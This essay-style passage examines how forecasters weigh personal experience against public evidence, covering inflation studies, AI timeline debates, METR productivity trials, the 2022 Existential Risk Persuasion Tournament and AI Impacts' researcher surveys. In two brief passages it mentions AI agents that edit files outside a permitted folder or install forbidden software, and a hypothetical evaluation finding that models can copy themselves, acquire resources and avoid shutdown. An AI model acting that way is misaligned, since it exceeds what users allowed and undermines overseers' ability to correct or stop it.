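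The estimated weight on personal experience, w, was 0.37, with a standard error of 0.10. If the staff expected inflation of 2% and a member's lifetime experience implied 4%, she would typically submit a forecast of about 2.7%. This extra weight on experience probably didn't improve the forecasts. Malmendier and colleagues cite earlier work by Christina and David Romer, who found that the committee's departures from the staff forecast made its own forecasts less accurate.

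Most of the variation behind the 0.37 estimate came from changes in the whole committee's position over time, because inflation was low and steady in those years and members at any one meeting had fairly similar lifetime forecasts. Members' forecasts were on average 0.17 to 0.32 points above the staff's, depending on the period they were forecasting, and their lifetime forecasts were also higher. Anything else that made the committee expect more inflation than its staff did could therefore produce a similar pattern. To address this, Malmendier and colleagues compared members within the same meeting, and the estimate roughly doubled.

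The households' 0.67 comes from comparing people in the same quarter, and the closest equivalent for the committee is the comparison within meetings. The committee's 0.37 is therefore not evidence that expertise cuts the effect by nearly half. In the within-meeting comparison, the experts gave experience from their own lifetimes at least as much weight as the households did. I would not make a stronger claim, because members' experiences differed so little.

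The effect also appears in members' votes and speeches. Between 1951 and 2014, a member whose lifetime forecast was one standard deviation higher than her colleagues' was about a third more likely to dissent in favour of tighter policy and about a third less likely to dissent in favour of looser policy. Formal dissents are uncommon, so these are large relative changes in small probabilities. Members with higher lifetime forecasts also gave speeches that leaned more towards higher interest rates. Malmendier and colleagues roughly estimate that a committee relying only on the staff forecast would have set rates half a point to a full point lower in the 2000s, but they don't account for how the economy would have responded to those lower rates.

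Living through high inflation might make someone dislike inflation more without making her expect more of it. Votes and speeches could reflect either change. The forecasts are better evidence that beliefs changed, because members were asked only what they expected. Malmendier and colleagues rely on the forecasts for this reason, but they think it may be impossible to separate dislike from expectation cleanly.

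### Experience as practice

Benchimol, El-Shagi and Saadon (2020), in *Do Expert Experience and Characteristics Affect Inflation Forecasts?*, studied experience in the sense of years spent forecasting, along with forecasters' earlier jobs at central banks, universities and financial firms. They did not test whether the inflation a forecaster has lived through affects her forecasts, so their results neither confirm nor contradict those for central bankers.

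The study used forecasts of monthly US consumer-price inflation from Bloomberg's survey between 1997 and 2017, along with the forecasters' career histories, found mostly on LinkedIn. Of the 151 forecasters found, it kept the 112 who had made more than one forecast. They were forecasting a figure that the government would soon publish for a month that had ended or nearly ended. Contributors to the survey can see one another's forecasts and change their own until shortly before publication.

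Practice should help, because each time the government publishes the true figure, a forecaster learns a little about how good her private signal is. In the model that Benchimol and colleagues use, she eventually gives that signal the right weight. If that holds in practice, forecasters who see enough outcomes would outgrow the overconfidence that Adam and colleagues found, but forecasters of AGI don't see enough outcomes.

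The evidence for this improvement is weak. Over the whole period, forecasters' errors shrank as they gained experience, and their forecasts moved closer to the median. But neither change was statistically significant when Benchimol and colleagues analyzed the years before and after the financial crisis separately, and in the later years errors were estimated to grow with experience. Their equations include dozens of combinations of education, employer and location, but explain only about 4% of the variation in errors over the full period.

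In late 2008, early 2009 and much of 2015, forecasters disagreed about whether the next monthly figure would show deflation, or falling prices. The more experienced ones were less likely to predict deflation, even in the months when prices did fall, which account for 212 of the 336 forecasts in this part of the study. Former central bankers were also less likely to predict it, but for them the effect was not significant in the months when prices fell.

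Falling prices were unusual in the United States, so forecasters who had spent long careers mostly without them may well have found them hard to believe in. This is only a guess, because Benchimol and colleagues measured how long people had been forecasting, not what they had seen. If it is right, practice can make forecasters better at predicting ordinary months but worse at recognising unusual ones.

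### Trying a system or reading its scores

The equivalent claim about AI is that people revise their timelines more after trying a system themselves than after reading its benchmark scores. This sounds plausible, because a score of 70% on a list of programming problems means little to most people, while watching a program do an afternoon of their own work in ten minutes is hard to forget.

No published study seems to have measured how much weight AI forecasters, or the experts on survey panels, give to personal experience relative to the public record. The inflation studies could use birth year as a proxy for experience, because people born in the same year faced roughly the same prices. But two AI forecasters born in the same year may have used AI systems very different amounts, and few surveys that ask about timelines also record enough about use to measure the difference.

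Some panels collect written explanations, but counting how often forecasters mention their own use of AI would not show how much it influenced their forecasts. A forecaster may describe a memorable failure because it illustrates a view she already held, or leave out the experience that changed her mind because a benchmark sounds more respectable. An experiment would be more convincing. The organisers could show a whole panel the scores of a new system, give a randomly chosen half of its members free access to the system for a month, and compare how the two halves revised their forecasts.

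For now, the available evidence is forecasters' own testimony. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue on the online forum LessWrong, Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil discussed why their forecasts differed so much. They disagreed partly about transfer learning, where a system that has learned one task picks up another quickly. Erdil saw AI's weakness at this as a major reason to doubt that it would soon speed up the economy and AI research. Cotra thought companies could get around the weakness by training systems directly on AI research. All three said they would move substantially towards earlier dates if AI became much better at transfer, for instance if a system trained on one genre of video game quickly learned to play another. Anyone could read about such a result, so at least on this question, the evidence these forecasters said in advance would change their minds was public.

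About a year later, Cotra gave more weight to her own use of AI. She had expected to have an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) that could book flights, reserve restaurants and buy simple things well enough for her to want it. She thought this would come before AI could do programming tasks that take a person an hour, but the programming came first, and she said agents continued "to be useless to me". She couldn't tell whether this meant that impressive benchmark results would lead to less practical change than optimists expected, but it pushed her slightly towards later dates.

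Cotra's exchange with Kokotajlo that followed provides the closest thing to an estimate of how much weight she gave her own experience. She told him that if she had seen both the assistants she was expecting and benchmark progress twice as fast as she was expecting, her timelines would have matched his. By her account, then, the absence of those assistants offset some of what she would otherwise have concluded from the benchmark scores. That absence was partly public evidence, because anyone could see that she was not unusual and that few people outside programming relied on AI agents at the time.

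Kokotajlo drew a different conclusion from the lack of useful assistants in 2024. In a scenario he wrote in 2021, they arrive around the start of 2026, only a year or two before superintelligence, so their absence did not surprise him and gave him little reason to revise his forecast. Cotra agreed that what mattered was what one had expected beforehand. Many people assume that a technology powerful enough to transform the world will first become gradually more useful to them, so they should treat a useless assistant as strong evidence for a later date. People who expect AI to speed up AI research before it is much good at anything else should not treat it as strong evidence. Two forecasters can therefore have the same experience, give it different weights and both be consistent.

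Cotra also wrote that she deferred heavily on timelines to engineers at METR and at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They understood the arguments she cared about and had much more hands-on experience than she did, since she still didn't use AI regularly in her work. First-hand experience can thus influence even forecasters who have very little of their own. But if ten members of a panel defer to the same few engineers, their answers are less independent than they look, because the average includes the same impressions ten times.

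It isn't obvious whose personal impressions of AI deserve trust. Employees of AI companies see new systems early, but many of their jobs don't involve finding out how much useful work the systems can do. Heavy users in a small organisation may know more about that than a chip designer at a large one.

Personal experience pushes forecasters in different directions. It made Cotra a little more cautious, but a programmer whose agent now writes most of her code will probably be less cautious than if she had seen only the scores. Anyone who uses personal experience to explain why a panel's dates move slowly would have to show that most of its members have had disappointing experiences, or few recent ones, and that they weigh these heavily. Even the revisions that forecasters explain in public are hard to use as evidence of this. When Kokotajlo revised his forecast after the release of Claude Opus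 4.6, for example, the model's scores and the chance to use it had arrived at almost the same time, so it is difficult to tell how much each influenced him.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People can also misjudge their own experience. The best-known evidence is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A random draw decided whether they could use AI tools for each task.

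Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. With so few developers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain, and the data are compatible with a small one. But the trial does not support the developers' belief that AI had saved them a good deal of time.

The developers' unreliable estimates are a reason to doubt the anecdotes forecasters share. In the comment about agents, Cotra wrote that people seemed to be getting productivity gains of 5% to 30% from AI, and she used that range to judge whether a tenfold gain within a couple of years was likely. If those reports were equally unreliable, the range was a weak basis for a forecast in either direction.

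The trial does not show that outsiders judge better than people with direct experience. Becker and colleagues also asked experts in economics and in machine learning to predict the result. The economics experts expected AI to save 39% of the time and the machine learning experts expected 38%, and both groups were further off than the developers. The developers were also estimating how quickly they had worked, not forecasting anything about AI in general. Someone can misjudge her own speed and still be right to give that impression little weight in a timeline forecast.

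METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Developers who returned from the first trial now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% faster, but both estimates were uncertain enough to include no effect. METR considered the data unreliable mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without it. AI would probably have helped most with those tasks, so the measured gain was probably too low. Lower pay may also have changed who took part, and developers who ran several agents at once had trouble estimating how long each task took.

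METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but could not say by how much. This evidence is hard for a forecaster to interpret. The developers' reluctance to give up their tools suggests that they had come to value them, but the first group would also have said that AI was saving them time.

### What a user can learn that a score leaves out

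First-hand use can still provide evidence that benchmarks miss. Benchmark tasks usually come with clear instructions and an automatic way to check the answer, while real work often has neither. A user soon notices if an agent edits files outside the folder she specified or installs software she told it not to install, and she loses time to its mistakes. An agent that succeeds four times in five can be of little use if she has to check every result carefully to find the failure. The AI systems in METR's first trial already did well on programming benchmarks, but the experienced developers in the trial did not work faster with them.

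How much weight a forecaster should give a small amount of personal use depends on the question. Suppose an agent completes 80% of the 500 tasks in a benchmark, but a forecaster gives it 20 jobs from her own work and it completes 10. Her 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points because she tried so few jobs, while the benchmark's is less than 2 points. However, she doesn't know how well benchmark tasks represent real work. Suppose she thinks the two success rates could easily differ by 15 points (one standard deviation) in either direction.

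If she wants to know how often the agent will succeed at her own work, and has no other information, Bayes' rule gives her 20 jobs about 65% of the weight, and her best estimate is 61%. Her small sample gets more weight than the large one because it comes from her own work. If she wants to know how often the agent succeeds at office work in general, she must also allow for the difference between her jobs and other people's. If that difference also has a standard deviation of 15 points, her trial should get about 40% of the weight, and the estimate rises to 68%. Her trial should get even less weight in a forecast of AGI, which depends on how fast systems improve as well as how good they are now.

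A forecaster can give her own experience a lot of weight without making the mistake that Malmendier and Nagel found. She makes it if she gives 20 jobs as much weight as 500, or assumes that everybody's work is like hers. A panel could reduce both errors by asking its members to record how many jobs they gave an agent and how many it completed, then sharing the totals as public evidence that every member could use.

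Such records would need frequent updating. A ten-year-old memory of inflation may still be a reasonable guide, but AI systems change much faster. If time horizons double every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in early 2026, they grow eightfold in a year. At that rate, a forecaster who tried an agent twelve months ago, found it useless and hasn't tried one since is judging the technology by a system that could handle tasks only an eighth as long as today's.

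## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Knowledge of published benchmark scores goes out of date just as quickly. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, and his research group opened a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Entrants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The two most notable benchmarks were MATH, which has mathematics-contest problems that require a worked answer, and MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level.

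When the forecasts were made, the best score on MATH was 6.9%, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. On 30 June, Google published results for its model Minerva, which scored 50.3%. On MMLU, the forecasters expected 57.1% and the best score was 68%. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that both results fell in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Progress on a video benchmark was also somewhat faster than they expected, but progress on resisting deliberately altered images was slower.

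The MATH forecast would have looked much better if Google had published a day later. Hypermind's software also stopped entrants from giving very wide ranges on some questions. But Eli Lifland, an entrant who is now at the AI Futures Project, thought Minerva's score would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without that limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, for a separate forecast without the limit. Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

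It is less clear that these forecasters neglected public evidence. MATH was only months old and researchers had tried few models on it, so the forecasters had almost no trend to extrapolate. A reader of Steinhardt's post argued, with hindsight, that the history of other benchmarks should have made them less certain. Scores on LAMBADA, another language test, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

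### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute opened the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in June 2022, just as Steinhardt's first forecasts came due. Until the end of October, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts worked on 59 questions about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The institute later counted 172 questions, presumably because many of the 59 covered several years.

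Participants first forecast alone. They then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. In the third stage the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the two sides debated and forecast again. Participants submitted their final forecasts in the fourth stage.

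Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters will say. They also gave prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants stated their own forecasts separately from their predictions of everyone else's, so they had less reason than bank economists to adjust their own forecasts to stand out.

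Not all of the experts worked on AI. Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) quotes a superforecaster, Peter McCluskey, who noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he met. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) noted that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters.

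### Dates that depend on the question

Participants forecast when a single AI system would be able to pass a two-hour conversation test against a judge trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions well in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less. The superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the AI experts' was 2046. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) also reports their forecasts of when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. The AI experts gave 9%, 46% and 87%. Only nine AI experts answered the first question, and only five answered the second.

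Participants gave much later dates in an unpaid survey after the tournament. The survey defined AGI as AI that could cheaply replace all human labour, or transform the economy as profoundly. The median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, and the median AI expert gave it 20%. The answers were not always consistent. About 26% of superforecasters thought AGI by 2070 was at least as likely as not, but about 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years, a deadline only two years later.

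If small changes in wording can move answers this much, a later survey with a slightly different question can't show whether the forecasters updated. Even within the tournament, Hadshar reports how the spread of the dates changed, but not how far the medians moved. The standard deviation of the superforecasters' dates for the four-part milestone fell by 38%, while the AI experts' rose by 35%. There were only nine experts, so one or two changed answers could account for the rise.

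### What the first results showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored them. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI achieved on four tests. Two of these are QuALITY, which tests the understanding of long texts, and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students in which AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

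| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These are presumably the chances each group gave to a result at least that good. If so, each benchmark score alone was only a mild surprise to the experts. To judge the four results together, suppose each column described one person's beliefs. If the results were independent, the superforecaster would have given all four a joint chance of about 1 in 32,000, and the expert about 1 in 500. They weren't independent, because AI measures rise together, but the joint chance still can't be higher than that of the least likely result, which is about 1 in 43 for the superforecaster and 1 in 12 for the expert. So the experts may just have been unlucky, but the superforecasters' beliefs made the outcome improbable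 however the results were linked.

Across all 38 questions, though, the superforecasters were no less accurate than the experts. The most and least accurate of these groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

Both groups also expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

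The experts therefore expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts could reflect knowledge of AI, or just a greater readiness to believe in new technology. The climate results also count against the idea that these forecasters were generally slow to expect change, because they expected changes in that field that didn't happen.

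Individual forecasters did worse than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate but still didn't beat the trend rule. Anyone could look up the trends, so this is some evidence that forecasters added noise to public information. It is weak evidence about AI in particular, because many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. By contrast, a straight line through the MATH benchmark scores of 6.9% in 2021 and 50.3% in 2022 would have passed 100%, the maximum score, before mid-2024.

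### Minerva and the forecasts that moved

Minerva is the best test of updating in the tournament, because Google published it around the time participants were making their first forecasts. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares those forecasts with the final ones. The median submission date was in July for the first-stage forecasts and in October for the final ones.

In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%. They gave AI about a 5% chance of gaining another five points in two years, after it had gained more than forty in one year. Steinhardt thinks they had failed to anticipate Minerva, though some may have run out of time. The AI experts' first forecasts were much higher, perhaps only because they had already heard about Minerva.

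By the final stage, the superforecasters had raised their forecasts a great deal. One participant cited the results of Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". Their initial error therefore looks more like missing a piece of public evidence than giving it too little weight.

It is harder to say whether they then raised their forecasts far enough. The score was still high in their range after the upward revision, which is the pattern a positive b indicates in Coibion and Gorodnichenko's test. But that test needs many outcomes, and this is only one.

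Other forecasts from the same summer suggest that people could use public evidence to predict results on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks reasonably well a year ahead. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own predictions for June 2023. The actual MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th. The crowd forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better.

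The tournament asked about 2024 and 2030, not 2023, so Steinhardt couldn't score it in the same way. Instead he used the Metaculus forecast of August 2023 in place of actual results. It gave a 25% chance that the 2024 score on MATH would exceed the superforecasters' final 95th percentile, and a 50% chance for MMLU. The figures for the AI experts' 95th percentiles were 15% and 30%. If the forecasters had judged their uncertainty correctly and nothing surprising had happened since, all four figures should have been about 5%. But OpenAI had since released GPT-4, which scored 86.4% on MMLU, so part of the gap reflects news that came after the tournament.

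Steinhardt's own contest offers a stronger example of neglected public evidence. In summer 2022, Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU in June 2023 was 72.5%. Steinhardt pointed out at the time that combining two existing models, Minerva and Chinchilla, would already give 74.2%. The forecasters were in effect predicting that a year of research would achieve less than combining published results. One reader, however, wondered whether some forecasters had failed to update their old forecasts.

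Some participants had better information than the public record. One person in both the tournament and the Hypermind contest had seen GPT-4's results many months before the public, and recused himself from the MMLU question. Using those results would presumably have led him to raise his forecast. Economists who give their private information too much weight make their forecasts worse, but an AI forecaster with access to an unreleased model could have improved hers by giving that model's results more weight than the published scores.

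Debate can also move forecasts in the wrong direction, and the question about AI training costs is a likely example. The superforecasters' median for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, but Alexander cites a leak that put GPT-4's cost at $63 million. If the leak was right, GPT-4, which already existed during the tournament, had probably exceeded the 2024 forecast, though the superforecasters had no way of knowing. For 2030, both groups expected only about $100 million to $180 million. Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence in 2023, expected a run to pass $1 billion by 2025. According to a reader who checked the institute's full report, the experts had started much higher and come down after debate, while the superforecasters had gone up by less. The experts gave their colleagues' views some weight and probably ended up further from the truth.

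### Debate that changed few minds

Such movement was rare on the questions about risk. According to Hadshar's companion post on AI risk, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, while the median AI expert gave 3%. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. The institute found that few participants, even the most active, changed their minds.

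Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, consider this puzzling if participants were careful Bayesians, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs and nobody would soon prove them wrong about 2100. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

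Rational people can hear the same arguments and stay just as far apart. Suppose both sides hear an argument that is twice as likely to be available if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, each should double their odds, so the superforecaster goes from 0.38% to about 0.76%, and the expert from 3% to about 5.8%. Both have updated correctly, but their odds still differ by a factor of eight, and the gap in percentage points has nearly doubled. Debate brings people together when each side knows something the other doesn't, but does much less when they know the same things and started with different views of how fragile the world is.

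The other side's estimate is also evidence, so forecasters who respect their opponents' judgement should move towards it. In this tournament, each side had a reason not to move far. The superforecasters could point out that experts on AI risk often chose the subject because it worried them. The experts could reply that the superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions that resolved within about two years. The 2025 scoring didn't settle the argument, because participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk.

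The simplest explanation is that the debate was poor. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement complained that others had written their notes hastily and that feedback often took more than a week. McCluskey thought participants had spread their efforts to persuade each other over too many questions. He also found that many superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

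The institute then tried a more intensive debate, which its research director, Ezra Karger, described in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Twenty-two people, some very concerned about AI and some sceptical, each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The concerned group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%, and they converged very little. Karger thought that by the end they largely understood one another's arguments, so poor engagement is unlikely to be the main reason they disagreed.

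They also said in advance how much various events before 2030 would change their minds. Learning the answer to the best single question would, on average, narrow the 25-percentage-point gap between them by only about one point. The sceptics said they would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if an independent body such as METR concluded that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They gave this only about a 1% chance, so it contributed almost nothing to the change they expected. If it happened and they stayed at 0.1%, they would be under-updating.

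An unchanged estimate of risk is also weak evidence about whether a forecaster's timelines changed. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070, while AI experts gave 6%. Persuading the superforecasters that AGI was coming much sooner would have closed only part of the gap in risk estimates, because the two groups also disagreed about what would happen after AGI arrived. In the 22-person study, both sides gave about a 90% chance that AI better than humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking would exist by 2100.

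Alexander reports that in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the institute went back to a few participants, and most didn't want to change their forecasts. Metaculus users had raised their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 6% to 15% since summer 2022. This looks like under-updating by the tournament's forecasters, but the group was small and Alexander doesn't say how they justified keeping their forecasts. The institute's later panel is a better test because it asks the same people repeatedly.

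### A threshold already crossed

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute also published a study of how AI might affect the risk of biological attacks. Most of the experts in the study thought AI would not reach one critical capability until 2030 or later, but the institute later pointed out that AI had reached it in early 2025.

An expert who dates a capability to 2030 when AI already has it is wrong about the present, which is a different problem from giving news too little weight. She may have estimated the pace of progress quite well, but from a starting point that is years out of date. She could have neglected public evidence only if someone had run the test and published the result before she answered.

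Organisers can reduce this kind of error by showing forecasters the latest results, as the Survey of Professional Forecasters does with economic data, but that may not be enough. The participant who had seen GPT-4's results early recalled that Hypermind displayed current scores beside its questions. He suspected that this had led less informed forecasters to make lower predictions, closer to those scores.

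## AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers

Only nine AI experts in the tournament gave a date for its four-part AI milestone. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked far more people similar questions. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. The questions have hardly changed, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its questions as nearly identical to those asked in 2016 and 2022.

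The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines HLMI as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents should ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and consider only whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would use them. They should also assume that science continues without major disruption. A second question is about the "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

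| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | Years ahead | 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | late 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. To get these dates, the researchers fit a smooth curve to each respondent's pairs, average the curves, and report the year in which the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls. The result can differ a good deal from the median respondent's answer. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first survey, the median answer for full automation was 100 years, but the averaged curve gave about 120.

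AI Impacts published the fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. The survey's forecast of 2042 dates from the end of 2024, so it does not reflect anything that happened in 2025 or 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, then removed people it had invited by mistake. The response rate in 2023 was 15%.

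### How the date moved

Descriptions of the first shift, from 2016 to 2022, differ a lot. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reported that the expected wait for HLMI had fallen by eight years, from 45 to 37. Grace and colleagues later cleaned the data, which changed the 2022 date from 2059 to 2060, and wrote that the expected date had moved only one year earlier since 2016. Most of the difference comes from the six years that passed between the surveys. For a forecaster whose median date gets a year later every year, a date one year earlier is a seven-year revision.

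Even seven years looks small compared with the progress between the two surveys, when AI went from beating a champion at Go to writing fluent text and predicting protein structures. But the respondents may have expected rapid progress, in which case news of more should not have surprised them much. In 2016, 65% of them said their field had advanced faster in the second half of their career than in the first, and only 11% said the reverse.

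The date then moved 13 years closer in 14 months. In that time OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and AI became a subject for newspapers and governments. GPT-4 was the most important new evidence, but OpenAI had been selling access to similar, weaker language models since 2020. If ChatGPT mainly made researchers notice what those models had already shown, researchers had under-updated in 2022 and were catching up in 2023. If GPT-4 convinced them, the 2022 forecast may have been reasonable when they made it. The surveys had no question about what had influenced respondents.

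Forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. Grace and colleagues compared 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry and writing a hit song, and found that the expected dates moved one year earlier on average, with 21 tasks becoming earlier and 11 later. In October 2023, the old date for HLMI was about 36 years away and the new one about 23, a reduction of 36%. If the researchers had come to expect everything in 36% less time, a task they used to date to 2031 would have moved about two and a half years earlier. So they seem to have changed their minds mostly about how long after such tasks HLMI will arrive, and less about when the tasks themselves will be achieved.

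Between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, which were 14 months apart, the date moved another five years. In that period companies released better models at lower prices, and OpenAI introduced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Five years is a large revision compared with those across the first three surveys, excluding the jump after ChatGPT.

### How the wording moves the date

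Researchers surveyed in 2024 expected full automation of jobs 56 years after HLMI, and in 2022 the gap was more than a century. These gaps are surprising because jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task (HLMI) could presumably do every job.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the forecasts for the two questions differ. Only the HLMI question includes the instruction to assume that science continues undisturbed. The question on full automation follows several questions about particular occupations, including truck drivers and surgeons, and thinking about a surgeon's work may make automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have forecast when employers would actually replace people, although they were told not to.

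The answers also depend on how the question is asked. Half of the respondents give the years in which they think the chance of HLMI will reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half give the chance that it will arrive within 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023 the first group's answers put HLMI in 2040 and the second group's put it in 2057. AI Impacts weights the two groups equally because nobody knows which question format is more accurate, so its published date of 2047 falls between them. The 17-year gap between the groups is larger than any shift between surveys.

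The researchers' forecast dates for HLMI and full automation are half a century apart, but the expected waits shortened by similar proportions between 2022 and 2024. Between 2022 and 2023, the wait for HLMI fell by 36% and the wait for full automation fell by 34%, both measured from October 2023. Between 2023 and 2024, the reductions were about 23% and 20%. From 2016 to 2022, however, the HLMI date moved slightly earlier while the date for full automation moved more than twenty years later.

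Researchers who read the HLMI question strictly could also have good reasons to give a late date. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called "every task" a very high bar, because it includes physical work and requires machines to be both better and cheaper. A researcher who expects AI to do all office work by 2030 could still answer 2045 because she doubts that robots will soon be cheaper than plumbers. News about language models should hardly change her answer.

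### Milestones already passed

The surveys' questions about single tasks are easier to compare with events. The surveys count a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year, even if none tries. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to write high-school essays as well as people by 2026. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned the top grade in Advanced Placement US History, an optional college-level exam for high-school students that includes essays. The researchers also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but no robot could do that by then. These examples fit a broader impression that AI became able to do text tasks earlier than the researchers expected and manual tasks later, but two examples are too few to establish it.

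AI Impacts kept every task from 2016 in the later surveys, even those that AI had arguably already done. One was writing Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard way to sort a list. By the summer of 2022, thousands of programmers were using GitHub's Copilot, which could write quicksort on request, but the 2022 respondents still predicted that AI would not be able to do the task until later.

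The researchers fit a curve called a gamma distribution to each person's answers. The curve begins on the day of the survey and gives no probability to the past, so the combined forecast would be a future date even if every respondent knew that AI had already done the task. People answering in the second form could only say that the chance within 10 years was close to 100%, which fits both a task finished last year and one due in five years. The method also moves the forecast dates for achieved tasks later with each new survey, because those dates must fall after the survey. This may account for some of the 11 tasks whose dates moved later in 2023, and for part of the small average shift.

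A forecast many years ahead would be harder to excuse in this way, but someone who read the question carefully could still make one. In the quicksort question, the system receives only a specification of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. Copilot had learned from a vast amount of published code, which must have included quicksort many times. Someone who thought this violated the question's conditions could say that AI had not yet done the task.

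Some respondents were probably careless or poorly informed. Each answered questions about four tasks chosen at random from 39, so a specialist in computer vision might have had to predict when AI would reach a milestone in poker or mathematics. Another question was about how much slower progress would have been with half the funding or half the computing power. So many respondents answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect people misunderstood it.

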